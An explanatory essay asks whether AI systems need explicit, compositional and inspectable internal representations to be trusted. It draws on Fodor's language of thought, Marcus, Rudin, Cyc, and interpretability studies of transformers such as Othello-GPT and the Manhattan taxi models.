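# Do AI systems need explicit, inspectable, compositional internal representations to be trusted?

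## What does it mean for a representation to be explicit, compositional and inspectable?

Artificial intelligence (AI) systems hold information about the world in internal states that vary widely between systems. In a database or a rule-based program, engineers write the information in symbols that they can read. A neural network, the kind of system behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, acquires its information through training and stores it in a very large collection of numbers that nobody wrote. Some researchers hold that people can trust and correct an AI system only if it thinks in structured symbols that people can read. Their view draws heavily on the language of thought hypothesis, the idea that thinking operates on mental sentences with parts, grammar and meaning. Critics reply that networks form such structure without anyone building it in, that structure need not be readable, or that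 trust can rest on other evidence.

Much of the disagreement comes from words that writers on both sides run together. One small fact is enough to pull them apart.

### One fact in two machines

Suppose an engineer wants a machine that answers questions about capital cities. She can make a table with the columns "country" and "capital" and enter "France" and "Paris" in a row. A short program then looks up a country and prints its capital. Or she can train a neural network on a lot of text until it assigns the highest probability to "Paris" as the continuation of "The capital of France is".

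The table and the network both give the right answer. In the table, an inspector can point to the row that contains the fact. In the network, she can examine the weights and the activations, but neither resembles a row. The weights are numbers set during training, and they stay the same for every input. The activations are numbers the network computes anew for each input.

A representation is an internal state that carries information about something and that the system uses because it carries that information. If the engineer types "Paris is the capital of France" as a comment in her code, the comment carries the information, but it isn't a representation for the program, which skips comments when it runs. The row is a representation because the program uses its contents. If she changes its entry to "Lyon", the program prints "Lyon".

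Philosophers have often asked for more than the information and causal use that the definition above requires. Goldstein and Levinstein, in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, discuss five conditions from the literature: a representation should carry information, help cause behaviour, support recognisable reasoning, mirror the structure of what it represents, and result from some process of selection. It is also easy to confuse two senses of the word, as the philosopher Duede (2023) describes in *The Representational Status of Deep Learning Models*. AI researchers call an activation pattern a representation because of what it does inside the network, whereas philosophers of science use the word for a correspondence between a model and its target. A network can have useful activation patterns even if it is unclear whether any particular unit or weight corresponds to anything in the world.

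### Explicit and tacit

A representation is explicit if the information is stored in a distinct state that the system can use without much further computation. Otherwise the information is tacit. The cognitive scientist David Kirsh proposed the computation criterion in 1990. "The cube root of 125" and "5" refer to the same number, but a machine that needs the number 5 must compute it from the first expression. Explicitness is therefore a matter of degree. It also depends on the machine, since one with a stored list of cube roots needs only a lookup.

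Kirsh argued against the habit of modelling explicitness on printed words, which have a location, keep their meaning when moved, have a definite meaning, and need no translation for a reader who knows the language. In *Mental Explicitness*, the philosopher Steiner (2005) quotes Kirsh's conclusion that explicitness is really about "how quickly information can be accessed". Steiner thinks this confuses what a system can do with how it stores things, because a test of easy access doesn't distinguish a fact the system could retrieve from one it is using now. Steiner instead requires a distinct structure whose function at that moment is to carry the content. The structure may spread over many units and share some of them with other structures, but it may not coincide completely with another one. *Explicitness with psychological ground* also seeks a middle way, keeping a structural condition while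 treating explicitness as a matter of degree. Requiring both a distinct state and direct use is a similar compromise.

The row for France is explicit by that standard. The network's weights do not represent Paris explicitly, because many of the same weights contribute to answers about Rome, and the network has to run before anything specific to Paris appears. The activations are harder to classify. Partway through the computation there may well be a distinct pattern for "Paris" that later stages use immediately, in which case an answer that was tacit in the weights becomes explicit within a fraction of a second.

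Explicit knowledge is different from explicit representation. Drayson's *The psychology of implicit knowledge* uses this same fact about Paris as an example of explicit knowledge, which a person can bring to mind and put into words. A chatbot that prints the sentence shows that it can produce the words, but not how it stores the fact.

### The queen that comes out early

A program's code can be readable without stating everything important about the program. The standard example comes from the philosopher Daniel Dennett's *Critical Notice of J. Fodor, The Language of Thought* (1977), which reports what a designer of chess programs said about a rival program: "It thinks it should get its queen out early." The remark was useful because an opponent could usually count on chasing that queen around the board. But no line of the program, and no state it built while running, represented the idea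 that the queen should come out early.

*Inexplicit Information* (Cummins, 1986) describes several ways a chess program could bring its queen out too early without an explicit rule to do so. Suppose the program considers its pieces from lowest value to highest, and gets to the queen only when no lesser piece has an acceptable move. Suppose also that its scoring rewards aggression, because the programmer was thinking of the middle game. Few opening moves are aggressive, so the lesser pieces score badly and the program gets to the queen far too soon. Alternatively, the cause may lie partly in the opponents. The program tries to control the centre with weak tactics, good players exploit them, and the queen has to come out to protect the knights.

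Cummins adds a case in which the programmer did write an instruction to deploy the queen early. Even then, Cummins argues, the program merely executes the rule. It stores a record of where the pieces stand, but no statement of the rule that it could reason from or check against evidence. Drayson describes Dennett's case in similar terms, as information built into how a system processes things.

This complicates the view that trust should rest on readable parts. An auditor could read and correctly understand every line of the chess program and still not foresee what would happen to the queen, even though someone who had played against it a few times would know.

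### Parts, and people who can read them

A representation is compositional if it consists of reusable parts and its meaning depends on those parts and how they combine. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Language of Thought Hypothesis* describes complex representations that a system builds up from simple ones. The row for France is compositional because "Paris" can also appear in a table of rivers and "France" in a table of currencies, and because swapping the two entries would give the row a different, false meaning.

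A representation is inspectable if a person can find it and understand it correctly, with or without tools. Finding it is often easier than understanding it. Duede points out that we can see all the mathematics of a trained network, including every weight, but the network is still opaque because nobody can tell from the numbers what rules they implement.

Small changes to the engineer's table are enough to separate the three properties:

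- She replaces the whole row with the code 4071 and has the program print "Paris" whenever that code comes up. The stored item is explicit, but it has no parts to reuse.
- She keeps the columns, swaps every name for an arbitrary number, and loses the key. The program still matches countries to capitals exactly as before. A person reading the table learns nothing.
- She stores the capital's latitude and longitude and leaves the program to work out which city lies there. Anyone can read the entry, and it has reusable parts, but "Paris" is now tacit.

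"Inspectable" is also ambiguous. The usual word in machine learning is "transparent", and Lipton (2016), in *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, found at least three meanings for it. A model is simulatable if a person can work through every calculation from the input and parameters in a reasonable time. It is decomposable if each input, parameter and calculation has an intuitive explanation. Algorithmic transparency concerns the training procedure. Mathematicians can prove that training a linear model, which adds up weighted inputs, will reach a unique solution, but in 2016 they had no such guarantee for deep networks.

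A table with one row is simulatable, but one with ten million rows is only decomposable. Most people who call for inspectable representations want something like decomposability. Lipton doubted that some kinds of model are inherently transparent, since a long enough list of rules or a deep enough decision tree can be harder to follow than a compact neural network. Labeling a part also doesn't establish what it does. For example, in a linear model of flu risk, the weight on vaccination can be positive or negative depending on whether the model also includes old age, infancy and weak immunity.

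### Inside a transformer

Most of the large language models in this debate are transformers. A transformer first splits its input into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For example, it can split "The capital of France is" into five tokens, one for each word. It then turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers that has thousands of entries in a large model. Goldstein and Levinstein explain that, at this stage, a token's vector contains no information about the surrounding words.

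The vectors then go through a stack of layers. Every layer reads from the vector at each position and adds something to it, and researchers call this vector the residual stream. Within a layer, attention heads carry information between positions. For example, a head can add some of the information in the stream at "France" to the stream at "is". Neurons work on one position at a time. Each computes a single number from the vector there and, depending on the result, adds its own fixed pattern to the stream. After the last layer, the model converts the vector at the final position into a probability for every possible next token, including "Paris".

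Where in all this is the concept of France? Probably not in any single number. Researchers often look for a concept as a direction, which is a mix of the numbers in fixed proportions. Imagine a residual stream with only two entries, and let the direction for France be d = (0.6, 0.8). To find how much of that direction an activation x contains, multiply the matching entries and add the results:

x · d = x₁d₁ + x₂d₂

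A feature is a pattern in a network's activations, often a direction, that stands for one concept. Suppose the direction (0.6, 0.8) stands for France. The dot product of an activation x with this direction measures how strongly the France feature is present. For x = (2, 1), it is 1.2 + 0.8 = 2. For x = (0.8, −0.6), it is 0.48 − 0.48 = 0, so the France feature is absent even though neither entry of x is zero. According to the superposition hypothesis, a network stores more features than it has neurons by letting them overlap.

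### Reading a state and changing it

Researchers often look for a direction by training a probe, a small separate program that takes activations as input and predicts some property. In the best-known example, Li and colleagues trained a transformer, Othello-GPT, on lists of moves from the board game Othello, such as "F5 D6 C3", without giving it the rules or a picture of the board. It learned to produce mostly legal moves. The researchers then trained probes to predict from its activations whether each of the 64 squares was black, white or blank, and the probes were wrong 1.7% of the time.

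This doesn't prove that the model keeps track of the board. Goldstein and Levinstein describe two other possibilities. The activations might hold only a record of the moves so far, and a powerful probe could learn the rules of Othello during its own training and work out the board from that record. Or the board might be in the activations without the model using it. Millière and Buckner (2024), in *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models*, compare this to throwing block letters into a pond. Someone with good enough equipment could recover the word they spell from the ripples, but no one would conclude that the pond represents it. A probe tests only the first half of the definition of a representation, that a state carries information.

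A causal intervention tests the second half. The researcher changes an internal state, holds the rest fixed, and checks whether the behaviour changes as the explanation predicts. In the two-number example, subtracting 2d from (2, 1) leaves (0.8, −0.6), which removes only France. If the researcher then adds the direction for Italy and the model's answer changes from "Paris" to "Rome", that is good evidence that the model used the state as a record of the country. The prediction has to be specific, because scrambling a thousand activations at random would also change the answer but wouldn't show how the model represents France.

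Othello-GPT passed this kind of test. When the researchers edited the activations that encoded a square, the model's predictions changed to fit the altered board, even when that meant predicting moves that were illegal in the game as played. An intervention like this can show that a network uses a state, but not that it uses only that state. Goldstein and Levinstein mention later work in which a collection of rules of thumb accounted for some of the model's legal moves, alongside its model of the board.

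### Trust, and four separate questions

"Trust" can refer simply to an attitude. Lipton observes that a person might feel more at ease with a model they understand, even if the understanding serves no obvious purpose. Warranted trust is reliance on a system based on good evidence about how it will behave. Either can change without the other. For example, a neat row in a table looks just as reassuring when it wrongly contains "Lyon" instead of "Paris".

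The evidence needed to trust a model depends on what the model is used for. Lipton argues that if trust means only confidence that a model will perform well, high accuracy is enough and interpretability adds nothing. But a model that police use to forecast crime might be accurate and still reproduce racial bias from its training data, leading police to send even more officers to neighbourhoods that are already over-policed. Anyone considering handing control to a model also needs to know which cases it gets wrong and whether a person would have got them right.

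So the question of whether AI systems need explicit, inspectable, compositional representations contains at least four others.

1. Is the structure there at all? Designers may have built it in, or analysts may recover it from a trained network, and in a network the best evidence comes from interventions.
2. Can people read it? A structure can do its work perfectly well in a code that nobody has deciphered.
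3. Can people edit it? Changing "Paris" to "Lyon" in a table takes a second. In a network the same change may disturb other facts that share the same weights, and engineers can also change what a network does by further training, without having read anything.
4. Does warranted trust require any of these? Lipton points out that human beings have none of the three kinds of transparency, and people rely on one another all the time. They also have long experience of how other people behave, which they may not have with a new machine.

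## Why might trust in an AI system depend on readable internal structure?

People who want readable structure inside AI systems have different reasons, and they don't all want the same structure. Together they make four arguments, and someone could reject any one of them and still accept the rest.

### Rules that extend to unfamiliar cases

The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus (2020), in *The Next Decade in AI*, starts from reliability. His argument runs roughly like this:

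1. People can trust a system in open-ended settings only if it also works reliably in cases unlike its training examples.
2. Neural networks do well near their training examples but fail unpredictably further away.
3. A rule over variables, such as y = x + 2, works for every value of x, including values that nobody has tried.
4. No other known mechanism extends so reliably to new cases.
5. So a trustworthy system needs rules over variables.

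Marcus illustrates the second premise with a toy network trained to copy four-digit binary numbers. Its training examples, such as 0010 and 1010, are all even. The trained network correctly copies 1110 and 1100, which were not among the examples, but given 1111, it typically outputs 1110. A person sees at once that the rule is to copy the input. The network fails because even binary numbers end in 0, so the output unit for the last digit was only trained to produce 0, and nothing the network learned about the other digits carries over to it.

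Marcus wants systems with variables, instances, bindings that tie the two together, and operations that apply to any instance. Designers would build in this compositional structure alongside deep learning. It doesn't have to be readable, since a compiled program has all four ingredients and almost nobody can read one. The toy network is also limited evidence. Marcus acknowledges that success or failure depends heavily on how the designer sets up the problem, and a transformer applies the same weights at every position, so what it learns about one digit can carry over to another.

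In *How to Build Artificial Intelligence We Can Trust* (2019), Marcus and the computer scientist Ernest Davis also called for systems that grasp time, space and causality from the moment they are built. They searched Google for "Did George Washington own a computer?", which anyone can answer by comparing two dates, and found no correct answer in the first ten results. They thought that a system with such concepts could follow a general instruction not to harm people. That argument is weak, because a system that can represent harm can use the concept to cause harm as well as to avoid it.

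In the most recent and loosest version of the argument, *The Future Is Neuro-Symbolic*, Belle and Marcus (2026) defend neuro-symbolic AI, a family of methods that combine neural networks with symbolic reasoning. Engineers can add a logical constraint during training, or have a language model translate a puzzle into logic for a separate solver. Belle and Marcus consider some such combination "likely necessary" for progress but not sufficient, and they deny that it is a magic solution for trustworthiness. They admit, for example, that a network trained with a logical constraint may still violate it.

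### The Manhattan taxi study

*Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (Vafa, Chen and colleagues, 2024) provides better evidence about unfamiliar cases. The researchers took pickup and drop-off points from New York taxi records and generated routes between them on a map of Manhattan with 4,580 intersections and 9,846 streets. They wrote each route as a line of text with a start, a destination and a sequence of compass directions, then trained transformers to predict the next direction. They trained one model on only shortest routes, one on slightly varied shortest routes, and one on 91 million random walks, without giving any of them the map.

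Between 96% and 99% of the models' routes were possible on the real streets, and 97% of the routes from the shortest-path model were the shortest available. The researchers then checked whether the models treated Manhattan as one consistent place. If two taxis have reached the same corner by different routes and have the same destination, the same continuations are open to both. On a measure of whether the models followed this rule, where the true map scores 1, the shortest-path model scored 0.10 and the random-walk model 0.50.

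Vafa and colleagues also drew the street map implied by the random-walk model's routes. It had streets with physically impossible orientations and flyovers above other streets. As a control, they inserted errors into correct routes at the same rate as the model made them, and the resulting map was much closer to the real one. Finally, they added detours by replacing the model's choice with a random legal turn, with a set probability at each step.

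| Probability of a detour at each step | Valid rides, shortest-path model | Valid rides, random-walk model |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 99% | 99% |
| 1% | 69% | 99% |
| 10% | 8% | 100% |
| 50% | 0% | 97% |
| 75% | 0% | 74% |

So the model that planned the best routes could not cope with a few wrong turns.

Three of the taxi study's researchers also worked on *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (Vafa, Chang and colleagues, 2025), which trained a transformer on ten million simulated solar systems. The transformer predicted orbits almost perfectly. The researchers then trained it further to predict the force on each planet, and searched for a formula that fitted its predictions. Under Newton's law, the force is proportional to m₁m₂/r², the product of the masses divided by the squared distance. The transformer's predictions fitted a different formula for each of five samples, and one of these, cos(cos(2.19m₁)),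 didn't include the distance. This shows that the network didn't apply Newton's law to a new task, but not what its activations contained.

Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas (2026) did look at the activations in a later study, *World Modeling in Transformers*. They found a faithful map in the random-walk model, which changes the reading of the taxi result. For 99.6% of intersections, they could identify the taxi's position from the activations with at least 90% accuracy. When they edited the activations to move that position to a neighbouring corner, the model usually chose the correct turn from there.

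The errors arose because the model stores thousands of intersections as overlapping directions. Late in a long ride and far from the destination, the signal for the current intersection weakens. A wrong intersection can become more active, and the model picks a turn that is legal only at the wrong one. When Beckmann and colleagues kept reinforcing the correct position, the share of rides without an illegal turn rose from 91.5% to 97.3%, but success under detours rose only from 63.1% to 71.9%.

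In the shortest-path model, only 12.7% of intersections passed the same test, so its collapse is still good evidence that networks can fail on inputs unlike their training examples. But the random-walk model learned a usable map from varied data, without anyone building one in. The earlier team's impossible street map, drawn from behaviour alone, was misleading about what had gone wrong.

### Checking a system before it fails

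Finding the fault by looking inside is the point of the second argument:

1. Testers can try only a small share of the situations that a system will meet.
2. Where the stakes are high, even the first failure may cost too much.
3. Someone who can read the structure behind a system's behaviour can work out what it will do in untested cases.
4. A separate explanation of an unreadable system is no substitute, because it differs from the system somewhere.
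5. So high-stakes systems need readable structure of their own.

The fourth premise, from the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin's *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2018), is that explanations of an unreadable model can be wrong or incomplete. Researchers often train a second, simpler model to imitate the unreadable one and present it as an explanation. A perfect imitation would make the original unnecessary, and one that agrees with the original 90% of the time explains it wrongly the other 10%. Some explanations also leave out too much. In one of Rudin's examples, the regions highlighted to explain why a photo might be labeled a Siberian husky look almost the same as those highlighted for a transverse flute.

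Rudin wants designers to restrict the form of a model so that people can follow it. Depending on the field, that may mean using few variables, adding up points, or comparing a new case with known ones, none of which requires a language of thought.

Her objection is strongest against models that imitate the original network. An intervention like the one on Othello-GPT tests a claim about one internal state, so it doesn't have to reproduce the whole network. The third premise also has a problem, because Dennett's chess program had readable code, yet nobody could find its tendency to bring its queen out early written anywhere in that code.

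Thane Ruthenis, an AI safety researcher, aims in his *Research Agenda* (2025) to produce a model of the world "written in some symbolic language". Reading it would be like understanding a vast codebase while learning new physics from a textbook. The model would have no goals of its own, and people would search it for knowledge, including how to make AI safe.

Ruthenis expects compression to produce a readable world model. The world has levels, such as cells, organs and people, so a short description of it will reuse parts, and a powerful enough compression process should find them. If the process measures length in a language that people read, such as Python, a neural network is a long description because every weight adds to the length. The search can use any learning method. Ruthenis thinks earlier symbolic systems failed because symbols are poorly suited to learning, and he wants them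 only in the result. In an earlier post, *World-Model Interpretability Is All We Need*, he had hoped to find a readable world model inside a trained network.

*Research Agenda* answers the objection that any advanced world model will be a mess by arguing that people can already read their own, though it concedes in a footnote that parts of a human world model may be accessible only through intuition. The plan also depends on a compression process that nobody has built yet, and on the world having a short, orderly description. If much of what matters is irregular detail, the shortest description might be a long list of unexplained numbers.

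### Correcting one belief at a time

Even a well-checked system will contain mistakes, and some of its true beliefs will go out of date.

1. People can safely rely on a system over time only if they can correct its beliefs.
2. A good correction changes the false belief and whatever depended on it, and leaves everything else alone.
3. This is straightforward if the system stores each belief separately, with its source and its links to other beliefs.
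4. In a neural network many beliefs share the same weights, so a change to one can disturb others.
5. So a correctable system should store its beliefs separately.

Marcus and Doug Lenat make the fullest version of this demand in *Getting from Generative AI to Trustworthy AI* (2023). Lenat founded Cyc, a decades-long project to write down common sense in formal logic. The paper lists sixteen capabilities that a trustworthy general AI should have. One is to revise earlier beliefs and answers when new information arrives, and to tell people if necessary that it has withdrawn an answer. Another is to trace any conclusion back to its sources.

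In their worked example, Cyc has to determine whether a person who sees their daughter take her first step is smiling. Its rules include that a daughter is one of a person's children, people love their children, a first step is a significant accomplishment, an accomplishment by someone you love makes you happy, and happy people smile. The program assumes that the person is not smiling and combines the rules until it reaches a contradiction. It then returns the chain of steps as its answer to "Why?". Each rule holds only by default. If an editor records that this particular parent doesn't love the child, that step fails and the other rules stay the same.

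Lenat and Marcus want structure that is explicit, compositional and inspectable, in a logic about as expressive as English. They propose pairing language models with Cyc rather than building this structure into the models themselves. Cyc would challenge a language model's false statements, generate true ones to train it on, draw further conclusions from its output, and supply explanations with sources. The language model would help translate English into Cyc's logic. When they asked GPT-3 to translate a question about touching a blue object in Paris, it mistakenly represented the date as doing the touching.

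Separate storage is less tidy in practice than the third premise suggests. To run fast enough, Cyc uses more than 1,100 specialised reasoning modules, some with their own redundant versions of the knowledge, so a correction has to reach every version. A single step of reasoning could also yield tens of billions of new conclusions, so an editor who can see the rule she changed still can't survey everything that changes with it.

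### Reasons for a decision

The last argument would apply even to a system that never made a mistake.

1. A person whose liberty, health or livelihood depends on a decision has a right to the reasons that actually produced it, so that they can contest them.
2. A story that merely fits the decision is not the reason for it.
3. For an unreadable system, people can offer only such stories.
4. So decisions of this kind should come from systems that people can read.

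Rudin's main example is COMPAS, a commercial tool that American courts use to estimate whether someone will be arrested again. The news organisation ProPublica fitted a simple model to its scores, found that race helped to predict them, and accused COMPAS of bias. Rudin replies that the simple model may have used different information from COMPAS. Age and criminal history are correlated with race in the data, so race could help to predict the scores even if COMPAS did not use it.

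COMPAS also uses more than 130 inputs. If clerks mistype 1% of them, the chance of at least one error on a form is 1 − 0.99¹³⁰, or about 73%. A defendant who can't see the calculation is unlikely to notice the error.

Rudin compares it with a model that a learning algorithm produced from Florida data. The algorithm looks for the list of rules that minimises

share of cases misclassified + λ × number of rules

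where λ is the price of an extra rule. If λ is 0.01, a rule must reduce errors by at least one percentage point to earn its place. The winning list has three rules. It predicts an arrest within two years for men aged 18 to 20, for people aged 21 to 23 with two or three prior offences, and for anyone with more than three. Everyone else gets a prediction of no arrest. It is about as accurate as COMPAS.

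The list is unfair to a nineteen-year-old man with a clean record, but he can see that his age and sex were the whole reason, and his lawyer can say so in court. Rudin therefore suggests that, for certain high-stakes decisions, nobody should deploy an unreadable model if a readable one performs equally well. She says she has never seen a high-stakes problem that needed an unreadable model, though her evidence comes mostly from tables of meaningful variables rather than open-ended conversation.

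Readable structure is not enough for trust if the owner keeps it secret. Rudin thinks people could probably follow COMPAS if its makers published it. Cyc has a similar problem. *Building Trustworthy AI by Addressing its 16+2 Desiderata with Goal-Directed Commonsense Reasoning* (2025) points out that it is a closed, proprietary system.

### The case against building structure in

In his essay "The Bitter Lesson", Rich Sutton, a founder of reinforcement learning, gave the best-known reply to the first argument. As Marcus quotes him, Sutton concluded from 70 years of AI research that general methods that take advantage of computation win "by a large margin". Sutton argued that building in human knowledge of a subject complicates methods and makes them less able to benefit from more computing power. Marcus answered that Sutton's examples, such as games and speech recognition, are closed problems,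 whereas common sense is open-ended.

Yann LeCun, a pioneer of deep learning, agrees with Marcus that machines need internal models of the world. But in *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence* (2022), he proposed that networks should learn those models from observation and use them to plan, without hand-written rules. On this view, designers should build networks that can learn structure and let training produce it. The random-walk taxi model is a small example of a network learning structure through training.

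Both replies concern what makes a system capable, and neither shows that anyone can check, correct or question the result. Sutton's lesson does indirectly challenge the other arguments, because developers will be reluctant to use readable structure if it reduces performance. Rudin denies that it has to, at least for the kinds of data she works with, and Ruthenis tries to avoid the loss by leaving the learning method open.

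### What the proofs of 2026 change

In 2020 Marcus could cite GPT-2's failure on a simple counting problem. When told that two of six frogs had left a log and three had joined, it gave the new total as seventeen. "The Mathocalypse" (October 2026), by the computer scientist Scott Aaronson, describes an AI proof of the Unique Games Conjecture that OpenAI released that month. The conjecture is a central question about which problems are hard even to approximate. Also that month, OpenAI and Anthropic each refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a long-standing assumption about how slowly computers must solve a basic logic problem. Anthropic reported in "A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT" (October 2026) that an internal Claude model had found the core algorithm with no human input.

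These results cover infinitely many cases, as rules over variables are meant to, and no system could have copied them from its training text. They refute the claim that networks can reason abstractly only if designers build symbols into them.

One could still make the weaker claim that AI systems need a symbolic component somewhere. Belle and Marcus count Google DeepMind's AlphaProof as neuro-symbolic because its language model works with Lean, a program that checks formal proofs, and OpenAI's proof of the Unique Games Conjecture also has a Lean version. But a checker only accepts or rejects what something else proposes. If a symbolic tool outside the network is enough, the network's own states don't need to be symbolic, let alone readable. Some of the worry about reliability also remains. A hundred failed attempts don't make the final proof any worse, but a medical adviser has to be right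 with each patient, usually without a checker.

The other three arguments do not depend on networks reasoning badly. A more capable system is harder to check, because testers can try a smaller share of what it can do. A network that proves theorems still stores its facts in shared weights, so an outdated fact is no easier to replace. Mathematicians can judge a proof without knowing how the system found it, because the proof contains all the reasons. But a prisoner given a high risk score gets no such reasons to examine, however capable the system that produced it.

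## Why did Fodor argue that thought needs a language-like code?

Marcus's case for rules over variables draws on an older dispute about human minds. In *The Language of Thought* (1975), the philosopher Jerry Fodor argued that people think in an inner code with its own words and grammar, often called Mentalese. Medieval philosophers such as William of Ockham had held similar views. Fodor added the idea that the mind works like a computer, which gave him an account of how a physical brain could reason. He was not trying to establish when people should trust machines.

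### Belief as a relation to a sentence

Suppose Mary believes that there is orange juice in the refrigerator. According to Fodor, she has a mental sentence with that meaning, and it functions as a belief. She draws conclusions from it, and if she wants juice, it helps cause her to go to the kitchen. In general, a person believes that p if and only if some mental sentence S means that p and S functions as a belief in that person's thinking.

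Philosophers often say that such a sentence is in the person's "belief box". If the same sentence were in Mary's "desire box", she would want there to be juice in the refrigerator. The boxes are shorthand for how the mind uses a sentence and don't refer to compartments in the brain. But the sentence itself is supposed to be a real physical state, probably a pattern of activity in neurons.

Thinking is then a series of mental sentences in which earlier ones cause later ones. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, someone moves from "whales are mammals" and "Moby Dick is a whale" to "Moby Dick is a mammal". Logicians had already found rules of inference that depend only on the form of sentences. Given "all F are G" and "a is F", write "a is G". Anyone can follow this rule without knowing what the letters stand for, and true premises always give a true conclusion. Alan Turing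 had described in 1936 how a machine could follow such formal rules. A machine can therefore derive new truths about whales from known ones without understanding anything about whales. Fodor thought the brain was such a machine, which would explain how a physical organ can reason.

Fodor first argued that psychology already assumed a language-like code. The only remotely plausible models of perception, decision-making and language learning were computational, he argued, and computation needs symbols to work on. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes his reason for accepting the consequence: "remotely plausible theories are better than no theories at all." That was a good reason only while there were no other theories. In the 1980s, connectionist researchers began to model the mind with neural networks, which store no sentences, so Fodor now needed arguments based on what minds can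 do.

### Endless thoughts from a finite stock

Fodor and Pylyshyn set out several such arguments in *Connectionism and Cognitive Architecture* (1988). The oldest, which they took from Noam Chomsky's work on language, concerns productivity, the capacity to think indefinitely many different thoughts. Anyone who can think about John's daughter can also think about John's daughter's daughter, and so on. A finite brain has no room for a separate symbol for each of these thoughts, but it can produce them from a small set of parts and rules for combining them, provided the rules also apply to their own results. So thoughts probably consist of reusable parts.

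The argument's weak point is that nobody has ever had infinitely many thoughts. Fodor and Pylyshyn compare thought with arithmetic. A person who can add knows how to add numbers too long to handle in her head. With pencil and paper she can add longer numbers without learning anything new about addition, because the limit was her memory and not her knowledge.

The connectionists David Rumelhart and James McClelland objected that human grammar soon reaches its limits, citing sentences like "The man the boy the girl hit kissed moved", which people can hardly follow. Fodor and Pylyshyn replied that people easily understand another sentence with clauses inside clauses. Their example resembles a line in the nursery rhyme about Jack's house, and goes from a dog to the cat it chased, then to the rat that the cat ate.

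Fodor and Pylyshyn also argued that an engineer can add memory to a Turing machine by lengthening its tape, without changing its program, but adding memory to a network means adding units, which changes the network itself. This is less of a problem for a transformer, which can, within limits, read a longer text with the same weights.

A person can accept all of this and still deny that people have an infinite capacity, since nobody will ever use it in full. Fodor and Pylyshyn agreed to leave open whether people have this capacity, because they had another argument that relies only on thoughts people actually have.

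### John loves the girl, and the girl loves John

Any native speaker who understands "John loves the girl" also understands "the girl loves John". Fodor and Pylyshyn call this connection between abilities systematicity. A tourist with a phrase book, by contrast, can learn to say that Granny's cat is on Uncle Arthur's mat without knowing how to say that Uncle Arthur's cat is on Granny's mat.

If sentences have parts, it is easy to explain why a speaker who can say "John loves the girl" can also say "the girl loves John". "John" and "the girl" are both noun phrases, and the speaker can put a noun phrase on either side of "loves". If each sentence were a single unbroken symbol, learning one would not teach the speaker the other, just as learning "rabbit" does not teach "tree".

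*Some Remarks on Jerry Fodor's Arguments for a Language of Thought* identifies the premise that extends this argument from English to thought. Language expresses thought, so understanding a sentence means grasping the thought it expresses. People who understand both sentences can therefore think both thoughts. Since people who can think one of these thoughts can also think the other, Fodor and Pylyshyn infer that the mental representations behind them have the same parts in a different arrangement.

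A representation can have parts and still not explain systematicity. A network could represent "John loves the girl" by switching on three units, for John-as-lover, loving, and the-girl-as-beloved. But John-as-beloved would be a separate unit, no more connected to John-as-lover than to "has a handle". A mind built this way might well be able to think that John loves the girl but not that the girl loves John. To explain systematicity, the same symbol for John must be able to fill either role, and something must record which role it currently fills.

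The symbol also has to keep its meaning from one sentence to another. In "kicked the bucket", "bucket" doesn't refer to a bucket, so knowing the word doesn't help anyone understand the idiom. Fodor and Pylyshyn consider what would happen if all language worked like that. Turtles are slower than rabbits, and rabbits are slower than Ferraris, so turtles are slower than Ferraris. If "slower than" changed its meaning between the premises, the conclusion wouldn't follow.

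### Inferences that come in families

If John and Mary went to the store, then John went. The same conclusion follows if John, Mary and Susan went. Anyone who can draw it from lists of two and four people can also draw it from a list of three. Fodor and Pylyshyn take this inferential coherence as further evidence of structure, and they compare two simple machines to show why.

The first machine writes symbols on a tape. Whenever a sentence of the form "P and Q" appears there, the machine writes P. This one rule covers every case, however long P and Q are, because "P and Q" literally contains P.

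The second machine is a small network. One unit stands for "A and B", another stands for "A", and a connection lets the first excite the second. The first unit has no part that means A. Only its label has parts, and the label is there for the human reader, so the machine would run the same way without it. Because the unit has no such part, every inference of this kind needs its own connection. A network could therefore handle lists of one, three and five people but not two or four.

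Real minds don't have such gaps. Fodor and Pylyshyn conclude that inference must respond to the form of a thought, so thoughts must have a form. Marcus later made much the same point using the rule y = x + 2.

### The dilemma for neural networks

Fodor and Pylyshyn used these arguments to put connectionists in a dilemma.

1. Minds are systematic, and this is no accident.
2. A theory of the mind has to explain why they are, and it isn't enough for the theory to permit it.
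3. Suppose a network's representations have no constituents, meaning parts with meanings of their own. Then nothing about the network rules out a mind that can think "John loves the girl" but not the reverse, and systematicity remains unexplained.
4. Suppose instead that they do have constituents, and that the network's operations respond to them. Then the network is running a language of thought, and connectionism describes only the hardware.

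So connectionism is either inadequate or not an alternative to Fodor's theory. Spreading each representation over many units doesn't help, because a pattern can cover a thousand units without any smaller part of it having a meaning.

Fodor and Pylyshyn accept that someone could build a systematic neural network, although people often take their argument as a proof that this is impossible. They object that someone could just as easily build an unsystematic one. Symbolic systems differ from networks in this respect only by degree. A programmer could write a symbolic program that bans "the girl" from the subject position, but she would have to add a rule specifically to do so, whereas one would expect such gaps in a network of unstructured units.

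In the most discussed reply, Paul Smolensky and others deny the fourth step. They argue that a network, unlike a written sentence, can have usable constituents without storing them as literal parts.

The dilemma has less force in engineering than in psychology. Psychologists want to know why every mind is systematic, but an engineer needs only one systematic machine and may not care whether its design guaranteed this or its training happened to produce it. She still has a reason to prefer the guarantee, since she can't test every pair of thoughts.

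### Six marks of a language of thought

Defenders of the hypothesis now argue for it differently. In *The best game in town*, Quilty-Dunn, Porot and Mandelbaum (2023) list six properties that a language of thought typically has, and look for them in experiments on perception, infants, animals and snap judgements. They mostly set aside productivity and systematicity, and no longer claim that the hypothesis is the only possible theory.

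| Property | A quick test |
|---|---|
| Discrete constituents | Can "pink" drop out of "pink square" and leave "square" intact? |
| Role-filler independence | Is it the same "John" in "John loves Mary" and "Mary loves John", and the same role of lover whoever fills it? |
| Predicate-argument structure | Does the representation apply a property or relation to something, so that the result can be true or false? |
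| Logical operators | Is there a symbol for "not", "and", "or" or "if" that works in the same way on any content? |
| Inferential promiscuity | Can the mind reason from the representation automatically, without the help of a spoken language? |
| Abstract content | Can the representation stand for bottles in general, with no particular shape or colour? |

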